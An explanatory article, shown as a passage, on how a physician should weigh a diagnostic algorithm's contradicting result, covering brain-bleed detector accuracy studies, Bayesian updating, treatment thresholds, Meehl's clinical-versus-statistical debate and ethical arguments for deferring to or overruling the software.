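# When a diagnostic algorithm contradicts the physician: what the physician should do

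## What it means for a diagnostic system to contradict a physician

A diagnostic system is software that outputs a diagnosis, a probability of disease or a warning about a patient. Many hospitals now use such software, and sometimes its output points to a different diagnosis or next step from the one the physician favours. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call this a disagreement for convenience. They do not mean that the software is an agent with opinions.

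Their article begins with a patient whose CT scan the physician reads as normal and the software flags as abnormal. In a fuller version of that case, a woman in her seventies might come to an emergency department after a fall. The radiologist on call reads her head CT and finds no bleeding inside the skull. A minute later, the hospital's detection software flags a suspected bleed on the same scan, marking a thin bright line along the falx, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain. Fresh blood and thickened membrane both look bright on CT. The patient is waiting, and the emergency physician wants to know whether to admit her or send her home.

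The position of the software's mark on a scan is not enough to tell whether the software or the physician is right. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran Aidoc, a commercial detector, on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. Thickened membrane at the falx, or at a similar fold lower in the skull, accounted for 35 of the 101 false flags. The thin fresh bleeds that the software missed were also mainly along these two folds.

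### Four outcomes and two errors

The radiologist can defer by accepting the software's reading, or override it by keeping the first reading. The bleed is either there or not, so there are four possible outcomes. If the radiologist defers and the bleed is real, the patient gets care she would otherwise have missed. If the radiologist overrides and there is no bleed, she goes home and the only loss is time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer over scans with a false flag.

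The other two outcomes are errors. A physician who defers to a wrong system manages a bleed that does not exist, and one who overrides a correct system sends home a patient who is bleeding inside her skull. The second error is usually worse. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 emergency scans in Stockholm and notes that a follow-up scan or a longer stay for observation limits most of the harm from a false flag. But a physician who wrongly believes an older patient has a bleed may withhold anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots, which the paper notes can cause severe harm.

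Either error can follow from a sensible decision. A radiologist who orders a second scan because a reliable system flagged the first has acted sensibly, even if the second scan is clear. But two habits cause errors that better judgement would avoid. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when the machine's record is better than one's own.

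Better software will not solve the problem. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that a system can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, and that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe.

### How different systems contradict a physician

Most of the devices on the market are for radiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations on the US regulator's list of AI devices up to June 2026, and the radiology panel reviewed 76.2% of them. A device that reads images can contradict a physician by flagging something the physician does not see, as in the head CT case, or by flagging nothing where the physician suspects disease. A physician who overrides a correct flag misses the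 bleed, but when the device wrongly flags nothing, the physician misses the bleed by deferring to it.

In Geneva, when the software and the residents disagreed about a real bleed, it was usually the software that had missed it. The software failed to flag 53 of the 331 bleeds, and the residents on call had reported 47 of those. The residents missed 12 bleeds, of which the software flagged six. Nobody reading the scans could see the software's output, so these are disagreements that would have arisen if they could. The comparison probably favors the residents slightly, because Pedrini and colleagues treated the senior radiologist's final report as the truth, and that report began as the resident's draft.

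Risk scores and alerts work from the patient's record. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which is built into the electronic record and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A bare score or warning gives the physician less to inspect than a marked scan does. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a heart condition or a stomach complaint. The physician suspects the stomach and plans outpatient follow-up. The system outputs a high probability of a cardiac event and a recommendation to admit the patient at once. The physician and the system therefore disagree about whether to admit the patient tonight as well as about the diagnosis.

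Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can return a ranked list of diagnoses with a supporting argument. The list may rank a different disease first or omit the one the physician favours. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a written case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the link between nerve and muscle. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that the physicians had never received. Researchers had planted the error to see how physicians would respond. The physician can check such an argument by looking for the test in the record, but the argument also makes a wrong answer look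 better supported than it is.

The four outcomes don't cover every case when there is a list of possible diagnoses. If the physician and the system disagree about whether there is a bleed, one is right and the other is wrong. But when ten diseases are possible, they can disagree and both be wrong, or each can be partly right, as Pozzi and colleagues stress.

### Accuracy, and why most alerts can be wrong

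How much weight a physician should give a flag depends on how often the system errs, and no single number measures that. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive emergency head scans from a Danish hospital. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which scans showed a bleed.

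| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55 | 203 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 578 | 586 |
| Total | 63 | 781 | 844 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, which group patients by whether they have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the test flags, which is 55 of 63, or 87%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, which is 578 of 781, or 74%.

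A radiologist who sees a flag does not know whether it is correct, and so needs to know how often each kind of result is wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of the system's positive results, or flags, that are wrong, here 203 of 258, or 79%. The false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong, here 8 of 586, or 1.4%. The scans date from 2021 and the software was version 1.0. The manufacturer has since released a version with much better reported figures.

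The false flags outnumber the true ones because only 63 scans showed a bleed and 781 did not. In two earlier studies of the same product, 52% of the scans showed a bleed. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the Danish study, the false discovery rate would fall to about 22%.

A detector with high overall accuracy can still be wrong in many of its alerts. One of the Stockholm detectors, whose maker asked to stay anonymous, classified 95.6% of scans correctly, but 105 of its 213 flags were wrong. Only 4.5% of the patients had a bleed, so a program that labeled every scan normal would have been right 95.5% of the time. Aidoc did far better there, with a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 99.0%. But in a clinic where one scan in 200 shows a bleed, 10,000 scans would include 50 bleeds, and Aidoc would flag about 45 of them along with about 100 scans without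 one. More than two thirds of its alerts would be wrong, even though it would classify about 99% of scans correctly.

A false discovery rate averages over all flags, including those the physician agrees with, so it can understate how often a contradicting flag is wrong. In Stockholm, about 20% of Aidoc's flags were false (39 of 198). But the first reader, usually a resident, had already reported 142 of the 159 bleeds Aidoc correctly flagged, so only 17 correct flags contradicted a normal reading. At least 18 false flags also contradicted a normal reading, because the first readers raised only 21 false alarms themselves. More than half of the contradicting flags were therefore wrong, even though Aidoc was the best of the three products. Working out how much such a flag should change the radiologist's estimate takes a separate calculation.

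### What each side has that the other lacks

Those 17 flags still matter because they marked most of the 24 bleeds that the first readers had missed. The readers mainly missed very small, shallow collections of blood over the upper surface of the brain. The software's false flags were often triggered by normal anatomy or artefacts that a radiologist would dismiss at a glance. Physicians and diagnostic systems make different kinds of errors, partly because they work from different information.

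The physician has private information, meaning facts about the patient that the system did not receive. A bleed detector receives only the images. The emergency physician has examined the woman, heard how she fell and can ask whether her head hurts, and the radiologist can call the emergency physician to find out. An old scan showing the same bright line along the falx might nearly settle the case by itself. Pozzi and colleagues add that patients describe illness in their own way, and that some of what they say will not fit any category the software can process. They also include the gut feeling that comes from years of practice, which is useful but hard to audit.

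A diagnostic system has the advantages of consistency and a large body of past cases. The Stockholm readings came from 49 on-call radiologists and 30 second readers, whose skill and alertness must have varied, while each detector applied one fixed threshold to every scan. But the past cases may come from distant hospitals. RAPID ICH was trained on American and Australian patients scanned between 2008 and 2018, and the Danish hospital got a much lower specificity than the manufacturer had reported. The same product can also perform differently at different hospitals. Aidoc's sensitivity was 90% in Stockholm and 84% in Geneva. Järlevi and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a system on their own patients before using it.

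A consistent detector also repeats its mistakes. Of the anonymous Stockholm detector's 110 false marks, 85 fell on the falx or the large vein beside it, compared with 7 of Aidoc's 39. The radiologist looking at the bright line along the falx therefore has good reason to discount the flag if it came from the anonymous product, and much less reason if it came from Aidoc. Radiologists can make this distinction only if they have seen where each product's false marks fall.

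### Who decides now

At present the physician decides. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association (AMA) likewise keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output or can reverse it before it takes effect. Who should decide has become a pressing question in 2026, partly because so many physicians now use AI. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, and 17% used one to assist diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of the physicians in another survey used AI daily. *Doctors argue their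 role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an August opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, which argues that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at much of this work and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. The AMA maintains that physicians must stay in the loop. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two academic physicians, accept that AI can match doctors at diagnosis from written cases but hold that someone must still answer for the decision, as UVA Research News recounts in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Physicians may also have to answer for it in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock juries that were harder on radiologists whom the software had contradicted. Pozzi and colleagues find that the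 rules let physicians override a system but do not specify when they should.

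## How far a contradicting result should change the physician's estimate

Marwaha and colleagues find that physicians don't know what to do when a system's prediction conflicts with their own. Probability theory has a standard procedure for this. The physician treats the system's output as one more test result, like a blood count, and asks how much more often that result occurs in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't.

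### Updating in odds

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the share of diseased patients who get one, divided by the share of healthy patients who get one. Bayes' rule, the theorem about how evidence changes a probability, then takes this form:

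odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose the radiologist in the head CT case has read the scan, seen only the thin bright line along the falx, and put the chance of a bleed at 5%. The software then flags the scan. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of scans without one, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds of a bleed therefore rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%.

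The same calculation can be done by counting patients. Of 1,000 people whose scans look like this one to this radiologist, 50 have a bleed, and the software flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have one, so only 45 of the 140 flags, or about 32%, are correct. The radiologist should take the flag seriously but still consider a bleed less likely than not. The assumed sensitivity and specificity, both 90%, are realistic. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.4% for a group of head CT systems. With those figures, a flag would raise the probability of a bleed from 5% to about 29%.

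The new estimate depends heavily on the starting one. The same flag raises a radiologist's estimate from 1% to only about 8%, but from 20% to about 69%. When the software flags nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, so an estimate of 60% falls to about 14%.

When a system outputs a probability, that number already includes how common the disease was among the patients the system learned from, so the physician should not simply adopt it. If 5% of those patients had a bleed and the system outputs 30% for this one, the scan has raised the odds from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about 8. The physician should multiply their own starting odds by that factor.

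### The rates that published figures leave out

A sensitivity of 90% is an average over all bleeds, including large ones that nobody would miss. The radiologist has already looked at this scan and seen no bleed, so if there is one, it is the kind this radiologist misses, and the software may well miss that kind more often too. If the software catches only 60% of them and still flags 10% of scans without a bleed, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 6 and the probability of a bleed from 32% to 24%.

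In Stockholm, Järlevi and colleagues compared three detectors and found that each caught a smaller share of the bleeds the first reader had missed than of all bleeds. Aidoc caught 90.3% of all bleeds but only 17 (71%) of the 24 that the first reader had missed. The two anonymous products caught 61.4% and 63.6% of all bleeds, but only 3 each of those 24. These shares may be too high. Eight of the 24 came to light only because at least one of the programs flagged them, and the count leaves out bleeds that every reader and program missed. With so few cases, Aidoc's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

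These numbers let us check the textbook calculation against the actual results. The first readers cleared 3,729 scans, of which 24 had a bleed, so a cleared scan had a 0.6% chance of one. For the anonymous detector that often marked the falx, the calculation uses overall sensitivity and specificity and gives a chance of about 12% after a flag. The actual figure was about 3%, since the detector's flags on cleared scans were right about 3 scans and wrong about 84 to 105, depending on how many of the first readers' 21 false alarms it shared. For Aidoc, the calculation gives about 36%, and the actual figure was between 30% and 49%. The calculation was therefore off by a factor of four for one product and roughly right for another. A hospital could have found out how well it worked for a given product only by comparing the software with its own radiologists scan by scan.

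Even if the physician and the algorithm are both well calibrated, their separate records don't show which is right when they disagree. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 5% of the cases given a probability of 5% turn out to have the disease. Suppose a calibrated radiologist gives 1,000 scans a 5% probability of a bleed, and 50 of them have one. A calibrated system gives 400 scans a 90% probability, and 360 of them have one. Forty scans are in both groups. All 40 could have bleeds, since the radiologist's group contains 50 scans with bleeds, or none could, since the system's group contains 40 scans without them. Both forecasters would be perfectly calibrated in either case.

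Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) gave a general proof of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. It covers every fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. Any rule that does more than always follow the same party will, in some settings, be less accurate than the least accurate party alone. Avoiding this requires knowing either that the parties' errors are independent or how their combined answers related to the truth in past cases. The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain, rather than, say, 95% confident. Following that party is always right, because no further evidence could change the answer.

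*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz neglected the overlap between the system's information and their own, and also gave the system too little weight. The two mistakes partly offset each other, since ignoring the overlap makes a flag look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Who is right when the two disagree

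A physician who knows only their own overall accuracy and the system's can still work out who is more often right when they disagree. Suppose the physician answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases and the system in 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9). If their errors tend to fall on the same patients, both are right more often, say in 76%.

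| Of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Both right in 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only the system right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the physician right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| System's share of disagreements | 69% | 78% |

The system is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the physician when the two make more of the same mistakes. It always has 100 more correct answers than the physician, and that whole lead comes from cases where they disagree, so the lead is a larger fraction of the disagreements when there are fewer of them. The system's share is 1/2 + (accuracy gap) / (2 × disagreement rate), which with these two accuracies can be anything from 67% to 100%. Philosophers of peer disagreement usually begin with the case where the two are equally accurate, and there the share is exactly one half.

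Overlapping errors increase false confirmation, where physician and system agree and are both wrong, from 20 cases to 60. A physician who thinks hard only when the system contradicts the diagnosis will miss all of these cases.

These shares also combine cases where the algorithm flags a disease and the physician finds nothing abnormal with cases where the physician suspects a disease that the algorithm has not flagged. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that looks for clots in the arteries of the lung, suggests that the difference matters. Follow-up scans confirmed the radiologists' judgment more often when they diagnosed a clot the software had not flagged than when they rejected one it had flagged. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the physician's and the algorithm's shares can also add up to less than 100%.

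### When overriding raises accuracy

In the independent case, a physician who always defers gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, and one who always overrides gets 800. A physician who usually defers but overrides in selected cases gains one right answer with each correct override and loses one with each mistaken override. These overrides therefore raise accuracy exactly when the physician is right in more than half of them.

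Overriding the algorithm helps only if the physician can pick out disagreements in which they are usually right, which is harder than it sounds. The physician is right in only 31% of disagreements, so overriding the algorithm in 60 of them at random would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 900 to about 877. If the physician instead chose 60 and was right in 40 of them, the number would rise to 920, more than either the physician or the algorithm could achieve alone.

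The same condition can be stated as odds. When the system and the physician disagree, the odds start at 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1, in the system's favour. To justify overriding it, whatever is special about this patient must favour the physician's answer by more than 2.25 to 1, or by more than 3.5 to 1 if their errors overlap. It must also be something not already reflected in the physician's usual accuracy of 80%. Physicians take a history and examine the patient in nearly every case, so a physician who cites the history again as a reason to override is counting it twice. Feeling sure is a good reason only if, in past disagreements, the physician was right more often when they felt sure.

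Private information can easily pass this test. Suppose the radiologist finds a scan from last year with the same bright line along the falx, and that such a match is 20 times as likely without a fresh bleed as with one. The odds of 9 to 19 after the flag fall to 9 to 380, and the probability of a fresh bleed drops from 32% to about 2%. The software did not use the old scan, so its flag does not weaken this evidence.

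### The broken leg

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often people have information like that. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. But Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Even if an equation predicts very reliably whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation.

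Later reviews supported Meehl's main finding. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal or superior to the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews with the patient, which is evidence against the view that the physician's advantage lies in talking to patients.

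The meta-analysis suggests that people rarely combine facts better than a good formula that has the same facts, and that the case for overriding the formula should rest on facts it lacks. It does not show that image-detection software is better than a radiologist, because its studies covered health and behaviour in general and none tested a modern image detector. In Stockholm, both anonymous detectors were less sensitive than either group of human readers.

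A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception. It is easy to verify, it nearly settles the question, and everyone knows how it should change the prediction. Most reasons people give are weaker. Every patient differs from the average in some way, so a physician who wants to make an exception can always find a reason. Physicians also get poor feedback on their exceptions. If the radiologist overrides a flag and sends the woman home, and she later collapses at another hospital, the radiologist may never hear of it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which Meehl himself wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concludes that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many.

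A physician who recognises every real "broken leg", a decisive fact the system lacks, can still make more errors by overriding whenever a case looks exceptional than by never overriding. Take 1,000 disagreements in which the system is generally right 69% of the time. Suppose that 20 involve such a fact and the physician spots all 20, but also sees an exception in 100 ordinary cases. The physician is right to override in the 20 and in about 31 of the 100. That makes about 51 correct overrides and 69 mistaken ones, so never overriding would have led to fewer errors.

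Defenders of clinical judgement reply that a formula built from past cases cannot give weight to a fact that was very rare in those cases or that nobody recorded. This is true, and Meehl concedes it in his example. Contrast dye left over from an earlier scan can look bright on CT, much like blood, and a detector that receives only the images has no record of the patient's injection that morning. Such facts are so rare that averages over many cases show little about them. A physician who finds one in every hundred patients can add at most one percentage point to overall accuracy, but for that patient the fact settles the diagnosis. Peng and colleagues derive a similar arrangement mathematically, in which one party decides by default and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

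### When the system's record does not fit the patient

Sometimes the physician has no decisive fact but has reason to think that the system's track record comes from patients unlike this one. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a fracture detector on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances and were right in 76 (88%). About two thirds of the tool's errors were missed fractures. Five radiologists who agree are more reliable than one, so a single physician should not expect to be right in 88% of such disagreements, but that figure is still far above the 31% in the worked example.

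The system may also be missing information. The software in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* did not use patients' earlier images, which can show whether a shadow is new or has been there for years. Regulators had also not cleared it for X-rays taken from front to back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand. A physician has little idea how accurate a result is if the system was not approved for that use.

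Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* that head CT is less reliable on older scanners, with less experienced readers and in patients with profound anaemia, whose blood looks less bright on the scan. Anaemia would presumably hamper both the software and the radiologist, so their agreement is weaker evidence in these patients. The algorithm's performance can also change when a hospital replaces its scanners, its mix of patients changes or the manufacturer updates the program, so earlier accuracy figures may no longer apply.

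A poor fit usually moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, where a result carries no information. With the 87% sensitivity and 74% specificity that RAPID ICH showed at the Danish hospital, a flag would raise the radiologist's estimate from 5% to about 15%, instead of 32%. The physician should then change their estimate less. But doubts about the software are not evidence that the scan is normal, so a physician who began at 5% has no reason to go lower.

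### From an estimate to a next step

So far the two errors have counted equally. In the head CT case they don't, since missing a bleed is usually worse than watching a healthy patient overnight. With a 32% chance of a bleed, the radiologist's normal reading is still probably right, but that doesn't mean the patient should go home.

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which testing or treating does more good than harm. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described such a threshold for treatment in 1975, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the threshold in the form used by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues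 (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If keeping a patient with a bleed in hospital does 19 times as much good as keeping one without a bleed does harm, the radiologist should act on the flag when the probability of a bleed is above 5%. If it does only 4 times as much good, perhaps because the patient would have to stop a badly needed anticoagulant, the threshold is 20%. A flag that raises the estimate to 32% exceeds both thresholds, so the radiologist should act on it even though there is a 68% chance that it is wrong.

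The software's output doesn't determine B and H. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, describe the diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer, as a prediction followed by a judgement, and argue that AI can supply the prediction while the physician keeps the judgement. Setting the threshold is one such judgement, and it should also depend on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and in their formula doubling the weight doubles the threshold. But setting the threshold doesn't entitle the physician to adjust the probability. A physician who is reluctant to admit patients should say so openly instead of lowering the 32%.

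The physician often has a third option, which is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without further tests. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change whether the physician treats.

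*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows that the range of probabilities in which a further test is worthwhile can be worked out from the treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. Suppose the treatment threshold is 20%, and a harmless test multiplies the odds of disease by 20 when positive and divides them by 20 when negative. The test is then worthwhile only if the probability of disease is between about 1.2% and 83%. Below that range, even a positive result would leave the probability under 20%, and above it, even a negative result would leave it over 20%. If the test carries risks, the range is narrower.

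On these figures, the flag in the head CT case does not change the next step. Both 5% and 32% lie between 1.2% and 83%, so the radiologist should have asked for the further test before the software flagged anything. A radiologist who began at 0.1% would reach 0.9% after the flag and could still send the patient home. One who began at 0.5% would reach about 4%, and for that patient the flag makes the test worthwhile. The physician's diagnosis and the software's result can differ sharply without affecting what the physician should do next, and it saves effort to check this before trying to settle which is right.

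Published thresholds for further testing vary, as they do for subarachnoid haemorrhage not caused by injury. This is bleeding around the brain that often comes from a burst artery and causes a sudden severe headache. When the CT is normal, a physician can do a lumbar puncture, using a needle in the lower back to check the spinal fluid for blood. *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2016) used Pauker and Kassirer's method and found that the puncture helps only when the chance of a bleed is around 5%. Rawson and colleagues give the useful range as about 2% to 7%. *Is a Lumbar Puncture Required to Rule Out Atraumatic Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2021) puts the threshold at 1.0%, which is about the chance that remains after a normal scan taken more than six hours after the headache began. It concludes that doing the puncture and skipping it are both reasonable, and that physician and patient should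 decide together.

A contradicting flag can put the physician's estimate between the two thresholds. Rawson and colleagues estimate that after a normal scan within six hours, read by an expert, the chance of such a bleed is about 0.15%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise it to 1.3%, which justifies a puncture under the 1.0% threshold but not under the 2% one. If the software catches only 60% of the bleeds that experts miss, the figure is 0.9%, and the patient needs no puncture under either threshold. The decision therefore depends on the right threshold and on the share of missed bleeds the software catches, and nobody knows either number precisely.

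The less a test burdens the patient, the lower the probability of disease at which it is worth doing, and several of the tests available to a radiologist are almost no burden. Calling the emergency physician or looking at an old scan takes minutes. A second reading is also a test, and is most useful when the second reader's errors differ from the first's. In Stockholm, a board-certified radiologist reread every scan within a few days and found 16 of the 24 bleeds that the first readers had missed. Aidoc found 17.

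## Ethical arguments for deferring, overruling or asking another physician

A second reader can catch the first reader's errors and, unlike software, can explain a reading and share responsibility for it. Some ethicists therefore think that a physician whom a system contradicts should ask a colleague. Others would follow whichever has the better record, the physician or the system, or leave the decision to the person accountable for it. Much of this work draws on an older philosophical debate about what people should believe when someone equally competent disagrees with them.

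### Peer disagreement

In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes on a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times and have been right about equally often. Christensen holds that each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga stated this position, the equal weight view, more generally in the same year. Before doing the sum, each friend can estimate how likely they are to be the one who is right if the two disagree. Once they do disagree, they should be that confident in their own answer. For peers, the estimate is one half.

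On the rival steadfast view, a friend who calculated correctly may stay confident because the bill supports that answer. This is little help to someone who can't tell who made the mistake. Even on the equal weight view, some answers deserve no weight. If one friend announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss it. A radiologist does much the same when dismissing an algorithm's flag on an obvious artefact.

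Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply the equal weight view to medicine. They treat fully licensed physicians as peers and add that physicians settle their disagreements by exchanging reasons. The friends in the restaurant would likewise go through the sum together. The equal weight view specifies how confident they should be until then.

A diagnostic system doesn't fit this description of a peer well. Peers have the same evidence, but a bleed detector receives only the images. Peers are also supposed to be similar in intelligence and freedom from bias, and Pozzi and colleagues doubt that such terms apply to software. And most software can't go through the sum with anyone. Elga's question still applies, because answering it takes only an estimate of who tends to be right when the two disagree, and a physician can have that for software.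 In the earlier example, where the physician was right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, with independent errors, the physician was right in 31% of their disagreements. Whether the system counts as a peer doesn't change that number, but it may affect whether the physician can justify acting on it, and most of the ethical dispute is about that.

The simplest way to treat the system as a peer is to average its estimate with the physician's. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the two sets of probabilities are added up and rescaled. For the 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a heart condition or a stomach complaint, if the physician estimates a 20% chance of a heart condition and the system's estimate is 90%, the average is 55%. It is not safe to assume, as this method does, that both estimates deserve equal weight whatever their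 records, or that a physician's 20% and a program's 90% are on the same scale.

### The case for deferring

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist who diagnoses one skin disease while an algorithm, with similar confidence, outputs another. The algorithm gives no explanation, so the dermatologist can't find out where either went wrong. They ask whether the dermatologist should wake a superior, in a passage that Funer (2022) quotes in *The Deception of Certainty*. They argue for deferring to the algorithm because its developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several expert clinicians, and a physician in doubt, especially a novice, does well to follow several experts. But they claim only that deferring is reasonable, and they stress that the physician can't judge how reliable an unexplained output is.

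The first premise is a weaker reason to defer than it seems. An algorithm that learns from experts also learns the errors they share, and that training doesn't guarantee good results on new patients, as the Danish hospital found with RAPID ICH. A hospital has a much better reason to defer if it has tested the product on its own scans and found it accurate.

Bjerring and Busch go further in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that once AI systems are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than the best practitioners in an area of medicine, practitioners will have a duty, other things being equal, to align their diagnoses with the system's. They assume that this will eventually happen in some areas. They reason that anyone who knows of a source that is better in all these respects should adopt its verdict, as a general practitioner who is unsure about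 an MRI scan adopts the specialist's. They allow that other considerations might override this duty. A physician may have practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

The principle about experts is hard to fault, so the argument depends on the assumption, particularly the word "knowledgeable". Bjerring and Busch cite a system for reading retinal scans that erred in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They also note that the gap shrank considerably when clinicians had the patients' histories and notes. They set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than even expert practitioners. That assumption rules out the physician's best reason to override, which is having information the system lacks. Without it, the duty to defer still applies to a radiologist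 who has only the scan, but not to one who has also found last year's scan with the same bright line.

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often overstate AI's accuracy. They also object to the view that a physician's trained eye merely excuses departing from the system's answer. A compromise based on the earlier test for overriding would be to accept a hunch as a good enough reason if similar hunches have usually turned out right.

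Bjerring and Busch's main point is that the duty to defer conflicts with patient-centred medicine, which treats patients as partners who share in the reasoning behind a decision. They do not recommend deference. They imagine a patient called Mary, to whom a highly accurate system using hundreds of variables gives a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Nobody can explain why her risk is so high, so when Mary asks, the practitioner can only cite the system's record. In a second version, the system ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormonal treatment that Mary would prefer. The practitioner can describe the side effects of each but can't tell her why the hormonal treatment would be so much less likely to work.

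The philosopher Alex London argues that physicians have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for many years without knowing much about how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium that way. Bjerring and Busch reply that a physician who prescribes a poorly understood drug can at least say who took part in the trials and how they fared. They add that a network might rely on a combination of coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes no sense to anyone. This difference is smaller than they suggest. A hospital can also tell a patient how many women with a similar score developed cancer, and how many of them were her age. It still can't tell her why she is one of them, but physicians often can't explain that with ordinary risk factors either.

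### The case for overruling

The main argument for letting physicians override a system is that software can't be held responsible for a mistake such as a missed bleed, so if software made the decision, nobody would be. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) call the remedy meaningful human control, which means that people, not computers, should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and ethicists now apply it to medicine.

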